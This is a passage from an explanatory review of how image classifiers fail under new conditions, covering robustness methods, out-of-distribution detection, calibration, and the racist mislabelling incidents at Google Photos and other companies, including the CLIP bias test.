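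SAGM improved average accuracy by about 2 points. Replacing ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, while keeping ordinary training, also improved it by about 2 points. Invariant risk minimisation did worse than ordinary training on all four datasets.

Gaps of this size are hard to interpret because the same method can score very differently when someone else runs it. In earlier results on TerraIncognita, CORAL scored 47.6% and ordinary training scored 46.1%. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports new runs of both, with CORAL at 41.6% and ordinary training at 49.0%.

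The benefit of a training method also depends on the starting network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2 to 4 points on three datasets for a new method when the pre-trained part of the network was held fixed. When the whole network could train and the test images were PACS photos, the new method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and invariant risk minimisation 95.2%. The network had already learned from ImageNet images, which resemble these photos, so the training method had little left to improve.

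Combining many ordinary networks is a more dependable way to gain accuracy. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes averaging either the predictions or the weights of 18 trained networks, which is generally more accurate than both ordinary training and methods designed for unseen conditions. The drawback is the computation needed to train so many networks.

### Classifiers that model the whole image

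An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier does the reverse and chooses the label y for which

$$p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

is largest, where p(x | y) is the probability of the image x given the label and p(y) is how common the label is.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, classified images with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to remove random noise from an image, given its correct label. To classify a photo, the researchers added noise to it and had the network estimate that noise once for each possible label. They repeated this with different noise and chose the label with the smallest average error.

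An ordinary bird classifier can rely largely on the background, but a generative model must also represent the bird, because the bird is part of the image. The generative method assumes that the bird's features are more consistent within each class than the background is.

All the networks in the comparison were trained from scratch. Li and colleagues used a language model instead of a diffusion model for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that the networks classify as toxic or harmless. "Hard cases" are the worst group, the new hospital for Camelyon17, or the worst region in later years for FMoW.

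| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, familiar data | Generative classifier, familiar data | Ordinary classifier, hard cases | Generative classifier, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

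The generative classifier's gains are much larger than those in DomainBed, and it needs no group labels. On the hard cases of every dataset, it beat the three other shortcut corrections in the comparison, which also had no group labels. On CelebA, its lead over the next-best method, which simply balanced the classes, was only half a point.

The diffusion model had about 15 times as many weights as ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and the generative model was the smaller one on CivilComments. Only some of the gains count as effective robustness. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers did better on the hard cases than their ordinary accuracy would predict. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they followed the same trend as ordinary classifiers and were more accurate on both ordinary and shifted data.

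Li and colleagues also tested the assumption on artificial data with one reliable feature and one shortcut. A simple generative classifier beat an ordinary one on the rare group when the reliable feature varied little within each class. When they made that feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did consistently worse. Generative classifiers that use diffusion models are also slow, because the model has to process the image several times for every possible label. Li and colleagues say they currently take too much computation to be practical.

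### Adapting to new images as they arrive

Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled images that a model receives after its release. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares more than 20 methods of this kind. Some adjust a few of the model's numbers for each new image, often to reduce the entropy of its softmax scores:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and about 0.83 when three labels have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other methods store information from earlier test images and compare new ones with it, or combine the model's answers on several altered copies of the same image. Most of them assume that the model's confident answers are usually right.

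The best method depended on the kind of shift. The table shows the method with the highest average in each column, along with CLIP on its own. The natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, A, R and Sketch, and the specialised tasks include recognising aircraft, textures and satellite images.

| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Specialised tasks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
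| TPS | The embedding of each label | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | Stored information about earlier images | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | Layers that rescale the image features | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

Even with the best of these methods, CLIP misclassified most of the corrupted images. TPS also raised accuracy on ImageNet's own test images, from 66.7% to 70.3%, so more than half of its gain on the natural shifts may come from a general improvement in accuracy.

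Adaptation can also sharply reduce accuracy. One method that adjusts the wording of the labels normally resets for every image. When the researchers let its changes accumulate, its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because each wrong but confident answer made further errors more likely. Two of the other methods scored below 5% on corrupted images, where CLIP without adaptation scored 25.5%.

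### Choosing settings without the new conditions

All these methods have settings, such as the size of a penalty or the length of training. Engineers normally try several values and keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution. A shortcut that works on the training images also works on these, so this procedure can select the model that relies most on the shortcut.

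*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) finds that versions of a model with high accuracy on held-out images often did poorly under the new conditions, and suggests this is one reason many methods score lower in DomainBed than they did originally. Using images from the new conditions to choose settings would solve the problem, but those conditions would then no longer be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

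A held-out set with labelled groups helps only if it has enough examples from each rare group. In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, each rare group had two held-out images. A classifier with 50% accuracy on a rare group has a one-in-four chance of classifying both images correctly. Among 20 such classifiers with independent errors, at least one will almost certainly get both right.

Even with more images, the held-out set may not show which settings will do best on the test set. On the follicle data, Delzer and Bender tried a method that removes the shortcut's direction from the embedding. The version that did best on the held-out images scored 76.6% on the test set, while another that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%. Test-time adaptation has no labelled images to guide the choice of settings, and in the CLIP study, the accuracy of TPS differed by 7 points between the best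 and worst step sizes.

Li and colleagues chose every setting by accuracy on familiar data, so their results do not depend on knowing the shift in advance. But using the same measure to choose between an ordinary and a generative classifier for CelebA would mean picking the ordinary one (92.4% against 91.2%), which is 19 points less accurate on the worst group.

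## Can a classifier tell that an image is unfamiliar?

No training method removes all of a classifier's errors under new conditions. The remaining errors would do less harm if the software could send the images it is likely to get wrong to a person. An ordinary classifier has no mechanism for this. For example, one trained on cats, dogs and cars has to give an aeroplane one of those labels.

### Three separate tasks

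Detecting new classes means finding images that show nothing in the label set. Failure prediction means finding the images that the classifier has labelled wrongly, whether or not they are unfamiliar. The two tasks can call for different responses to the same photo:

| Photo | Classifier's answer | New-class detector should | Failure predictor should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | Cat | Accept it | Accept it |
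| Blurred photo of a cat | Dog | Accept it | Flag it |
| Cartoon of a cat | Cat | Accept it | Accept it |
| Aeroplane | Car | Flag it | Flag it |

Some researchers count any image from outside the training distribution as unfamiliar, so a detector should flag a cartoon if the training data contained none. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that tests based on this definition ignore the classifier being monitored, and a detector gets credit for flagging the cartoon even if the classifier labeled it correctly.

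Calibration is the third task. A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels. Calibration is different from predicting failures. A classifier with 77% accuracy that assigned 77% confidence to every image would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding its mistakes.

### How detectors score an image

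Most detectors compute one number for each image and accept the image as familiar if the number is above a threshold. The simplest detector uses the largest softmax probability, which is 0.67 for a photo with raw scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car.

The energy score uses the same outputs before softmax:

$$S(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of a classifier's class scores is 2.41 for scores of 2, 1 and 0, and −7.59 for scores of −8, −9 and −10. This value can therefore differ between two photos with identical softmax scores.

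Other detectors measure how far the image's embedding e lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(e - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e - \mu_c)$$

where μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ records how much the training embeddings vary around their class averages in each direction. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the two vary independently. Moving two units away from the average adds (2/2)² = 1 to the distance in the first direction and (2/0.5)² = 16 in the second. The method therefore gives little weight to differences of a kind that is common in training. Another detector, kNN, uses the distance to the k-th nearest training embedding.

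CLIP-like models can also compare an image with the names of things outside the label set. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, describe a method called NegLabel, which computes

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x, t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x, t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x, \hat t_m)}, \qquad a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}$$

Here t_c is the text embedding of a permitted label, and t̂_m is that of an extra name. Suppose a photo of an aeroplane has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with both "cat" and "dog", 0.22 with "car" and 0.28 with "aeroplane". With only the three permitted labels, "car" gets a share of 79%. Adding "aeroplane" to the extra names reduces the permitted labels' combined share to 0.3%, and the detector flags the photo.

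The extra names can come from a dictionary or from a language model asked to list similar-looking things. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that learn a "no" version of each label.

### How many flags are right?

Suppose a detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones. The second figure is called FPR@95, and lower is better. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the detector flags 60 of them and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 495 familiar images (5% of 9,900), so only about one in nine of its 555 flags is correct.

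If half of the images were unfamiliar, the same detector would flag 250 familiar and 3,000 unfamiliar ones, and 92% of its flags would be right. FPR@95 and the other usual measure, AUC, are the same in both cases. AUC here is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Predicting the number of false alarms from either measure also requires an estimate of how common unfamiliar images are.

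Test results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports that the energy score had an AUC of 0.89 on images very different from ImageNet's classes and 0.76 on more similar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on a much stronger classifier. Across 11 older test sets, the best detector for each set wrongly accepted between 1.2% and 48.2% of the unfamiliar images, with the lowest rate on images of plants. Some of those sets contain ImageNet classes by mistake, which makes detectors look worse than they are. On NINCO, a set that people had checked for such mistakes, the best detector wrongly accepted 16.9%.

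Their own test set was much harder, and even the best detector accepted 65.0% of its images. It has 655 ImageNet validation images of things outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labeled "electric ray". ImageNet's makers had mistaken each object for one of the classes, so the set shows how detectors handle close lookalikes, not how often lookalikes occur. The researchers picked the best detector for each test set after seeing the results, so someone who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

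### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that these failures are built into the approach. They say that softmax-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and distance-based detectors measure whether an embedding is unusual. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

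Their main example is a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It must learn features that separate cats from dogs, but its training doesn't require features that separate animals from aircraft. If an aeroplane has a feature that the classifier uses to recognise cats, the classifier may label it "cat" with high confidence.

Li and colleagues found a similar failure in a small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Familiar photos can also make a classifier uncertain. If a photo shows two ImageNet classes, the classifier is unsure between them, and softmax-based methods separated such photos from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

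The paper also considers several proposed remedies:

- Averaging several networks, or otherwise measuring uncertainty about the network's weights, becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate. With enough data the weights are nearly certain, but unfamiliar images still exist.
- Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images helped on most tests of new classes. It also cost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on altered images of known classes.
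- Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble what turns up later. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers in this class put bottles and cans there too, but not hamsters or mice.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise finds that detectors trained on labelled unfamiliar examples tend to do better, but those examples need to cover the range of unfamiliar cases well.

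The best reply to the position paper is that a classifier can use features learned from far more than its own classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like model, on their difficult images. With only the ImageNet class names, it wrongly accepted 71.8% of the images. Adding the names of 20 lookalikes for each class, suggested by a language model, reduced this to 51.3%. Adding instead the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test set reduced it to 6.0%. The embeddings therefore contained most of the information needed to recognise these objects as unfamiliar.

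No real detector could have had that last list, because it came from the test's answers. The reply therefore counts against the claim that the features are inadequate, at least for broadly trained models, but someone still has to anticipate what will turn up. That may be feasible in a food factory but is much harder on a public road. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training usually helps, but they found that the largest model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still left an error of over 5%, even when they trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images.

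Some apparent failures to detect unfamiliar images are caused by faults in the tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUC of 0.326 on scanned documents to a test that mistakenly counted memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on them. Retraining the model without memos raised the AUC to 0.911. But the problem that the position paper describes remained. Across 19 corrected tests, a classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples could still find signs of unfamiliarity that detectors without such examples missed.

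### Does a more accurate classifier detect more?

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether better classifiers are also better at detecting unfamiliar images. It applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, which all had the same design and were trained on ImageNet, but by different methods.

Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then got slightly worse. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it. The decline is so weak that it is safer to conclude that extra accuracy stopped helping. Most of the less accurate networks had been through adversarial training, which may explain part of the initial rise.

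Krumpl and colleagues suggest that methods such as blending two training images compress the embeddings and bring the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together. In the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tests, more accurate classifiers tended to detect more unfamiliar images, but the classifiers also differed in size and were trained on different amounts of data.

The combination of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUC, more than either did alone. Several detectors performed best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, probably because researchers had developed them on it. An engineer who uses a newer training method therefore can't rely on these detectors' published results.

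### Red ink and black ink

Detectors are also better at noticing some kinds of foreign object than others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photos without ink marks or colour charts. They tested 40 detectors on photos with these marks or charts. Most detectors found red ink, which resembles a lesion, more easily than black, green or purple ink. The Mahalanobis method's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

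This is surprising, because something that looks less like the object of interest should stand out more. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

Red and black marks might have appeared on different kinds of photo, so the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts, and most detectors still did better on the lesion-like colours. The researchers also added small squares to chest X-rays. Detectors for networks trained on unaltered X-rays, where the heart is bright, found bright squares more easily. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to find.

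When the artefact's colour was unlike a lesion's, AUC fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods based on embeddings and 1.5 points for methods based mainly on the classifier's output. Anthony and colleagues found that the artefacts' colour differences lay largely in directions where the training embeddings varied a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to these directions, as in the example with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, but finding them required examples of coloured artefacts. Randomly changing the colours of training images had inconsistent effects.

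The networks' accuracy was lower on photos with the missed marks, by about 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 points for black ink.

### Predicting the classifier's own mistakes

A good detector of unfamiliar images can be useless for predicting a classifier's failures. The table gives average AUCs from Krumpl and colleagues' study. GRAM is a detector that compares an image's statistics in many layers of the network with those of the training images.

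| Detector | Right from wrong answers on familiar images | Correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones | Misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| kNN distance | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM detected unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the classifier had labeled the familiar ones correctly, but it did no better than guessing at finding the classifier's mistakes. The largest softmax score was much better at finding mistakes, but this also meant it often failed to distinguish misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

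The largest softmax score still doesn't reveal mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence. Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that small changes to an image's embedding affect this score along only one direction. In a vision transformer with 768 numbers in its embedding, an image can therefore be slightly unusual in the 767 other directions without affecting the classifier's confidence.

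Their method, CANARY, looks for unusual features in the part of the embedding that varies least. It removes the 512 directions in which correctly classified training images vary most, since these mainly separate the classes and softmax already reflects them. It then measures the distance from what is left to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class. Both this distance and the softmax score become percentiles, s_r and s_m, with higher values for more typical images, and the final score is

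$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

With w = 0.9 and both percentiles at 0.5, the score is −0.69. If s_r falls to 0.01 because the image is unusual for its predicted class, the score drops to −1.08, although the softmax confidence has not changed.

Shin and Kim tested five classifiers on 77 shifted datasets each, including corrupted photos, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. They chose all settings using only familiar images. On their main measure, CANARY matched or beat the softmax score in 382 of the 385 cases. The gains were often small. Average AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for the classifier whose softmax scores were least informative, and from 0.854 to 0.855 for the vision transformer. On that transformer, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 0.423, worse than guessing.

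CANARY cannot detect an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. Adding it to softmax takes little compute and rarely does harm, but it still misses most of the confident mistakes that softmax misses.

### Can the confidence scores be corrected?

The usual measure of calibration sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

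where group b has n_b of the N images. If 600 answers have an average confidence of 90% and are 80% accurate, and another 400 have a confidence of 60% and are 55% accurate, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a number T before softmax. With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a largest share of 0.51 instead of 0.67, but the chosen label stays the same. Engineers choose T using familiar images, and it stays fixed when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling worked on ordinary satellite images but left the calibration error on cloudy ones at 40 points. Combining several classifiers helped only partly.

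Calibration errors can be very large. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors of more than 55 points for uncorrected ImageNet models on ImageNet-Sketch. A network with an error that size that classified a quarter of the sketches correctly would have an average confidence of about 80%. The paper's own method, which is designed for shifts of this kind, often reduced the error to below 15 points. CLIP-like models start with much smaller errors. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average of 3.9 points before any tuning, across ImageNet-V2, Sketch, A and R.

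### What can a system do after a flag?

The simplest response is to abstain, or give no label. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and 125 of those errors are among the 250 images with the lowest confidence. If it abstains on these 250, it labels 75% of the images and gets 10% of those wrong instead of 20%. Abstaining on a random 250 would leave the error rate at about 20%. Researchers plot the error rate against the share of images labeled to compare failure predictors at every threshold.

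The right response to an unfamiliar image depends on the application. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists entering a failure state, asking a person and blocking the classification as possible responses. Its dataset comes from an industrial sorting machine, which can reject unknown items but wastes good food if it rejects too many. A photo app can leave a picture unlabelled, and its makers may also withhold a label that would be offensive if wrong.

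Sending an image to a person for review makes sense when the expected harm from an error is greater than the burden of the review. If an error is 20 times as bad as an extra review, and the reviewer is always right, the system should send the image whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. This rule requires calibrated confidence. If a classifier is 96% confident in its label for a sketch, the system will not send the sketch for review, even if the classifier is usually wrong about sketches.

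Reviewing flagged images also takes time. In the example with 10,000 images, a person spending ten seconds on each of the 555 flagged images would need about an hour and a half to find 60 unfamiliar ones, and would never see the other 40. If the classifier could learn to handle some of the flagged images, such as scans from a new hospital, training it to do so may be more useful than flagging them. In their position paper, Li and colleagues make this point about noisy images and images from new hospitals, for which users usually want a correct answer more than a warning.

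## Why did photo software label Black people as gorillas?

In June 2015, Google's new photo app put pictures of two Black friends in a folder labelled "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label, but does not appear to have published a technical cause. Explanations therefore rest on a few statements from people who worked at Google and on experiments with other image classifiers.

### The error and Google's response

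Google Photos came out in May 2015 and sorted users' pictures into folders such as "dogs" and "birthday party". On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, found one labelled "gorillas". *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reports that it held more than 80 photos he had taken of a friend at a concert nearly a year earlier. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), Alciné was in the photos too. The app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation.

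Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied that the error was "100% not OK" and, according to WBEZ, asked to examine the data in Alciné's account to find out how it happened. The next day, Zunger said Google would stop using the label, The Guardian Nigeria reported. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* adds that Google was working on longer-term fixes to image recognition and the words it applied to photos of people.

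The 80 photos are probably one error repeated many times. Alciné wrote that the app did this only with pictures that included this friend. Photos of the same person at the same concert tend to have similar embeddings, so a classifier that mislabels one is likely to mislabel most of the others. The number of other users who had such a folder is not publicly known.

### Blocking the words

Google's fix stayed in place for years. For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), WIRED uploaded 40,000 images, including many of animals, to Google Photos and searched them. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons, gibbons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked those four words.

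Five years later, the New York Times article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) repeated the test with 44 images and four companies' apps. Google Photos now failed to find baboons and orangutans too, so the block had apparently widened. Apple's app also failed to find most primates, although it found a picture of Gorilla Tape by reading the text. Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals at all.

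Google said it had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment, so its block is inferred from how its app behaved. Google Lens, a separate tool for searching the web with a photo, did not label gorillas either, but it returned pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. Its embeddings evidently captured the resemblance, which suggests that the network could recognise gorillas and Google was withholding the word.

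It is unclear whether Google Photos still blocks these words in 2026. The app now has a second search system, Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini models. *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (Mangalam, 2026) describes a button for switching between the two. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that neither system returned anything for "weed" or "cannabis", while "hemp" worked. Some words therefore still seem to be blocked, but nobody appears to have published a test of the primate words since 2023.

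### Similar errors elsewhere

In 2021, Facebook asked people who had watched a video featuring Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing "videos about Primates". According to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*, the video had been online for more than a year. Facebook called the prompt an "unacceptable error", switched off the recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause. The prompt alone doesn't show whether the software based the label on the images, the accompanying text or something else.

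Google had the same problem again with its Nest security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals. A person who worked there at the time told the New York Times that Google found the error during internal testing and fixed it before release.

A broader label can cause the same offence. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes an iPhone that filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". Apple's software was erratic in general, and a white colleague reported that it had given her children the same label. But when AlgorithmWatch tested versions of one picture with different skin tones, Apple's software applied "Animal" only to the darker-skinned figures, and Google Vision, an online labelling service, did the same with "Mammal". Darkening the skin of other cartoon characters was enough in most cases for Google Vision to label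 them as animals.

### Too few dark-skinned faces, or bad lighting?

The most direct evidence about the 2015 error comes from two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They told the New York Times that the training images included too few photos of Black people. Google's statements are consistent with this account. Zunger promised "better recognition of dark-skinned faces" in 2015, and a spokesman said in 2023 that the company had diversified its image datasets. But the former employees were unnamed and spoke eight years after the error, and Google has not published the training images or the classifier's scores.

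A shortage of dark-skinned people in the training photos could cause this particular mistake by leading the classifier to treat a dark face as evidence of a gorilla. Suppose 5% of the people in the photos have dark skin, while every gorilla has a dark face. A dark face then multiplies the odds of "gorilla" over "person" by 1/0.05, or 20. If 25% of the people had dark skin, it would multiply them by only 4. A real network combines many features, so skin colour would matter most when the other features are weak, as in a blurred or badly lit picture.

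According to Metz, a New York start-up called Clarifai had a similar problem with a pornography filter, which it trained on images from pornography sites and harmless stock photos. Most people in the stock photos were white, which was not true of the pornography, so the filter was learning to identify Black people as pornographic. Clarifai's problem was which label the photos of Black people had, so adding more photos in the same proportions would not have solved it.

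Zunger tweeted at the time that image recognition had trouble with obscured faces and with different skin tones and lighting. Cameras lose detail in dark areas of an underexposed picture, which would deprive a classifier of the features that distinguish a human face. This may well have contributed to the error, but in the AlgorithmWatch tests, changing the skin colour of a drawn character changed the label with no camera involved. Those tests were of a different Google product, and cartoons may have been rare in its training data, so they show only that this kind of mistake can happen without bad exposure.

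### The labels on offer

Removing "gorilla" from the label set stops the word from appearing, but the classifier may give the same photo another wrong label.

The choice of labels also affects which mistakes are likely. Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes are kinds of person (bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver), while many more are kinds of monkey and ape. An ordinary portrait fits none of these, so an ImageNet classifier has to label it as something else. Google Photos had its own labels, which Google has not published, and it is unclear how their scores compared for Alciné's photos.

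The full ImageNet hierarchy had the opposite problem. It contained 2,832 categories of person, and *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) argues that at most 158 of them should remain. The researchers filtered out the rest because some were offensive and others named things that a picture cannot show. A classifier trained on labels of the second kind can only predict them from clues such as clothing, skin colour or setting. The filtering left the 1,000-class version unchanged, so it did not affect most ImageNet classifiers.

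### Too little testing

The former Google employees also said the company had asked too few employees to test the feature before release. The limited testing explains why the error reached the public, but not why the classifier made it.

The number of testers matters because such errors can be rare. Suppose the fault appeared in the albums of one Black user in 1,000. If 50 Black employees tried the app, the chance that at least one would see the fault would be about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 Black testers. A company can do better by looking for the error directly, for example by running the classifier on a large, varied collection of photos of people and checking every animal label it returns.

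### When one error is much worse than another

Ordinary training doesn't penalize offensive mistakes more than harmless ones. If a network gives "person" a probability of 0.4 for a photo of a person, the cross-entropy penalty is 0.92, whether the remaining 0.6 goes to "concert" or to "gorilla". Google has not said what penalty it used, but cross-entropy is standard.

The costs can instead enter when the software decides whether to show a label. Suppose a photo shows either a gorilla or a person, and the probability of a gorilla is p. Let the harm of failing to label a gorilla be 1, and the harm of calling a person a gorilla be C. Showing the label has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C, and withholding it has an expected harm of p. The label should therefore appear only if

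$$(1-p)\,C < p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+1}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times worse than the other error, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or just over 99.9%.

Google has used a threshold like this for another label. AlgorithmWatch found in 2020 that Google's software applied the label "gun" to an image of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, but "tool" after someone lightened the skin. Google apologised, and Kayser-Bril reports that the "gun" label now appears only when its confidence score is very high.

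Like the rule for sending images to a person for review, this rule requires calibrated confidence scores, and label shift can make them miscalibrated. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of gorillas and people, and its scores are calibrated for that mixture. In personal albums, people might outnumber gorillas 50,000 to 1. A score of 99.9% for "gorilla" means odds of 999 to 1 that the image shows a gorilla in the training mixture, but only 999 to 50,000 in the albums, or a probability of about 2%.

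The same kind of arithmetic shows why a company might drop the label. Suppose a billion photos include 10,000 of gorillas and 500 million of people. A classifier that finds 90% of the gorillas and mislabels one person in a million would label 9,000 gorillas correctly and 500 people wrongly, so the label would be right about 95% of the time. But if mislabeling one person is as harmful as missing 1,000 gorillas, those 500 errors do as much harm as missing 500,000 gorillas, which far outweighs the benefit of finding 9,000. The label would break even only if the error rate fell to about one person in 56 million. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 167 million photos of people without a single error.

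Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while" on similar grounds. People rarely need to find a gorilla in their albums, and one error can do great harm. However, the calculation depends on the assumed ratio of 1,000 and compares keeping the label only with removing it. Zunger's idea of taking care with certain words in photos of people suggests a narrower rule. The software could hide primate labels only when it also detects a person, so most gorilla photos would keep their label. But the detector may miss the same faces that the classifier gets wrong. HP's face-tracking webcams, for instance, could not detect some people with dark skin.

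### OpenAI's test of CLIP

Researchers outside Google could not examine its 2015 classifier, but OpenAI tested its CLIP model for the same kind of error before such models were in wide use. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave CLIP 10,000 photos from FairFace, a dataset of faces annotated by race, gender and age. For each photo, CLIP chose from 14 labels that combined a race with a gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

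| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label more than twice as often as White faces, but it gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian faces, and to men (16.5%) more often than women (9.8%). A shortage of training photos is unlikely to explain the high rate for White faces, and the competing labels may explain it better. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, note that CLIP matches white people with the word "white" less strongly than it matches other groups with the words for them. The correct label may therefore have scored lower for White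 faces, making it easier for "criminal" to score highest.

The results for young people show even more clearly how much the list matters. The list had no label for children, and about 14% of people under 20 received a non-human label and about 18% a crime-related one. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" and kept the network and photos the same, the share of 10- to 19-year-olds with either kind of label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people over 70, it fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%.

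A model of this type can avoid these errors. *DataComp* (2023) repeated OpenAI's test on its own CLIP-style models and found that they classed at most 0.1% of the faces in any group as non-human. These models learned from filtered web images with the faces blurred, so a model does not seem to need many clear faces in its training data to recognise that a face is human. The models still made other errors, such as labelling about a fifth of Black men as female.

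### Do larger datasets make it worse?

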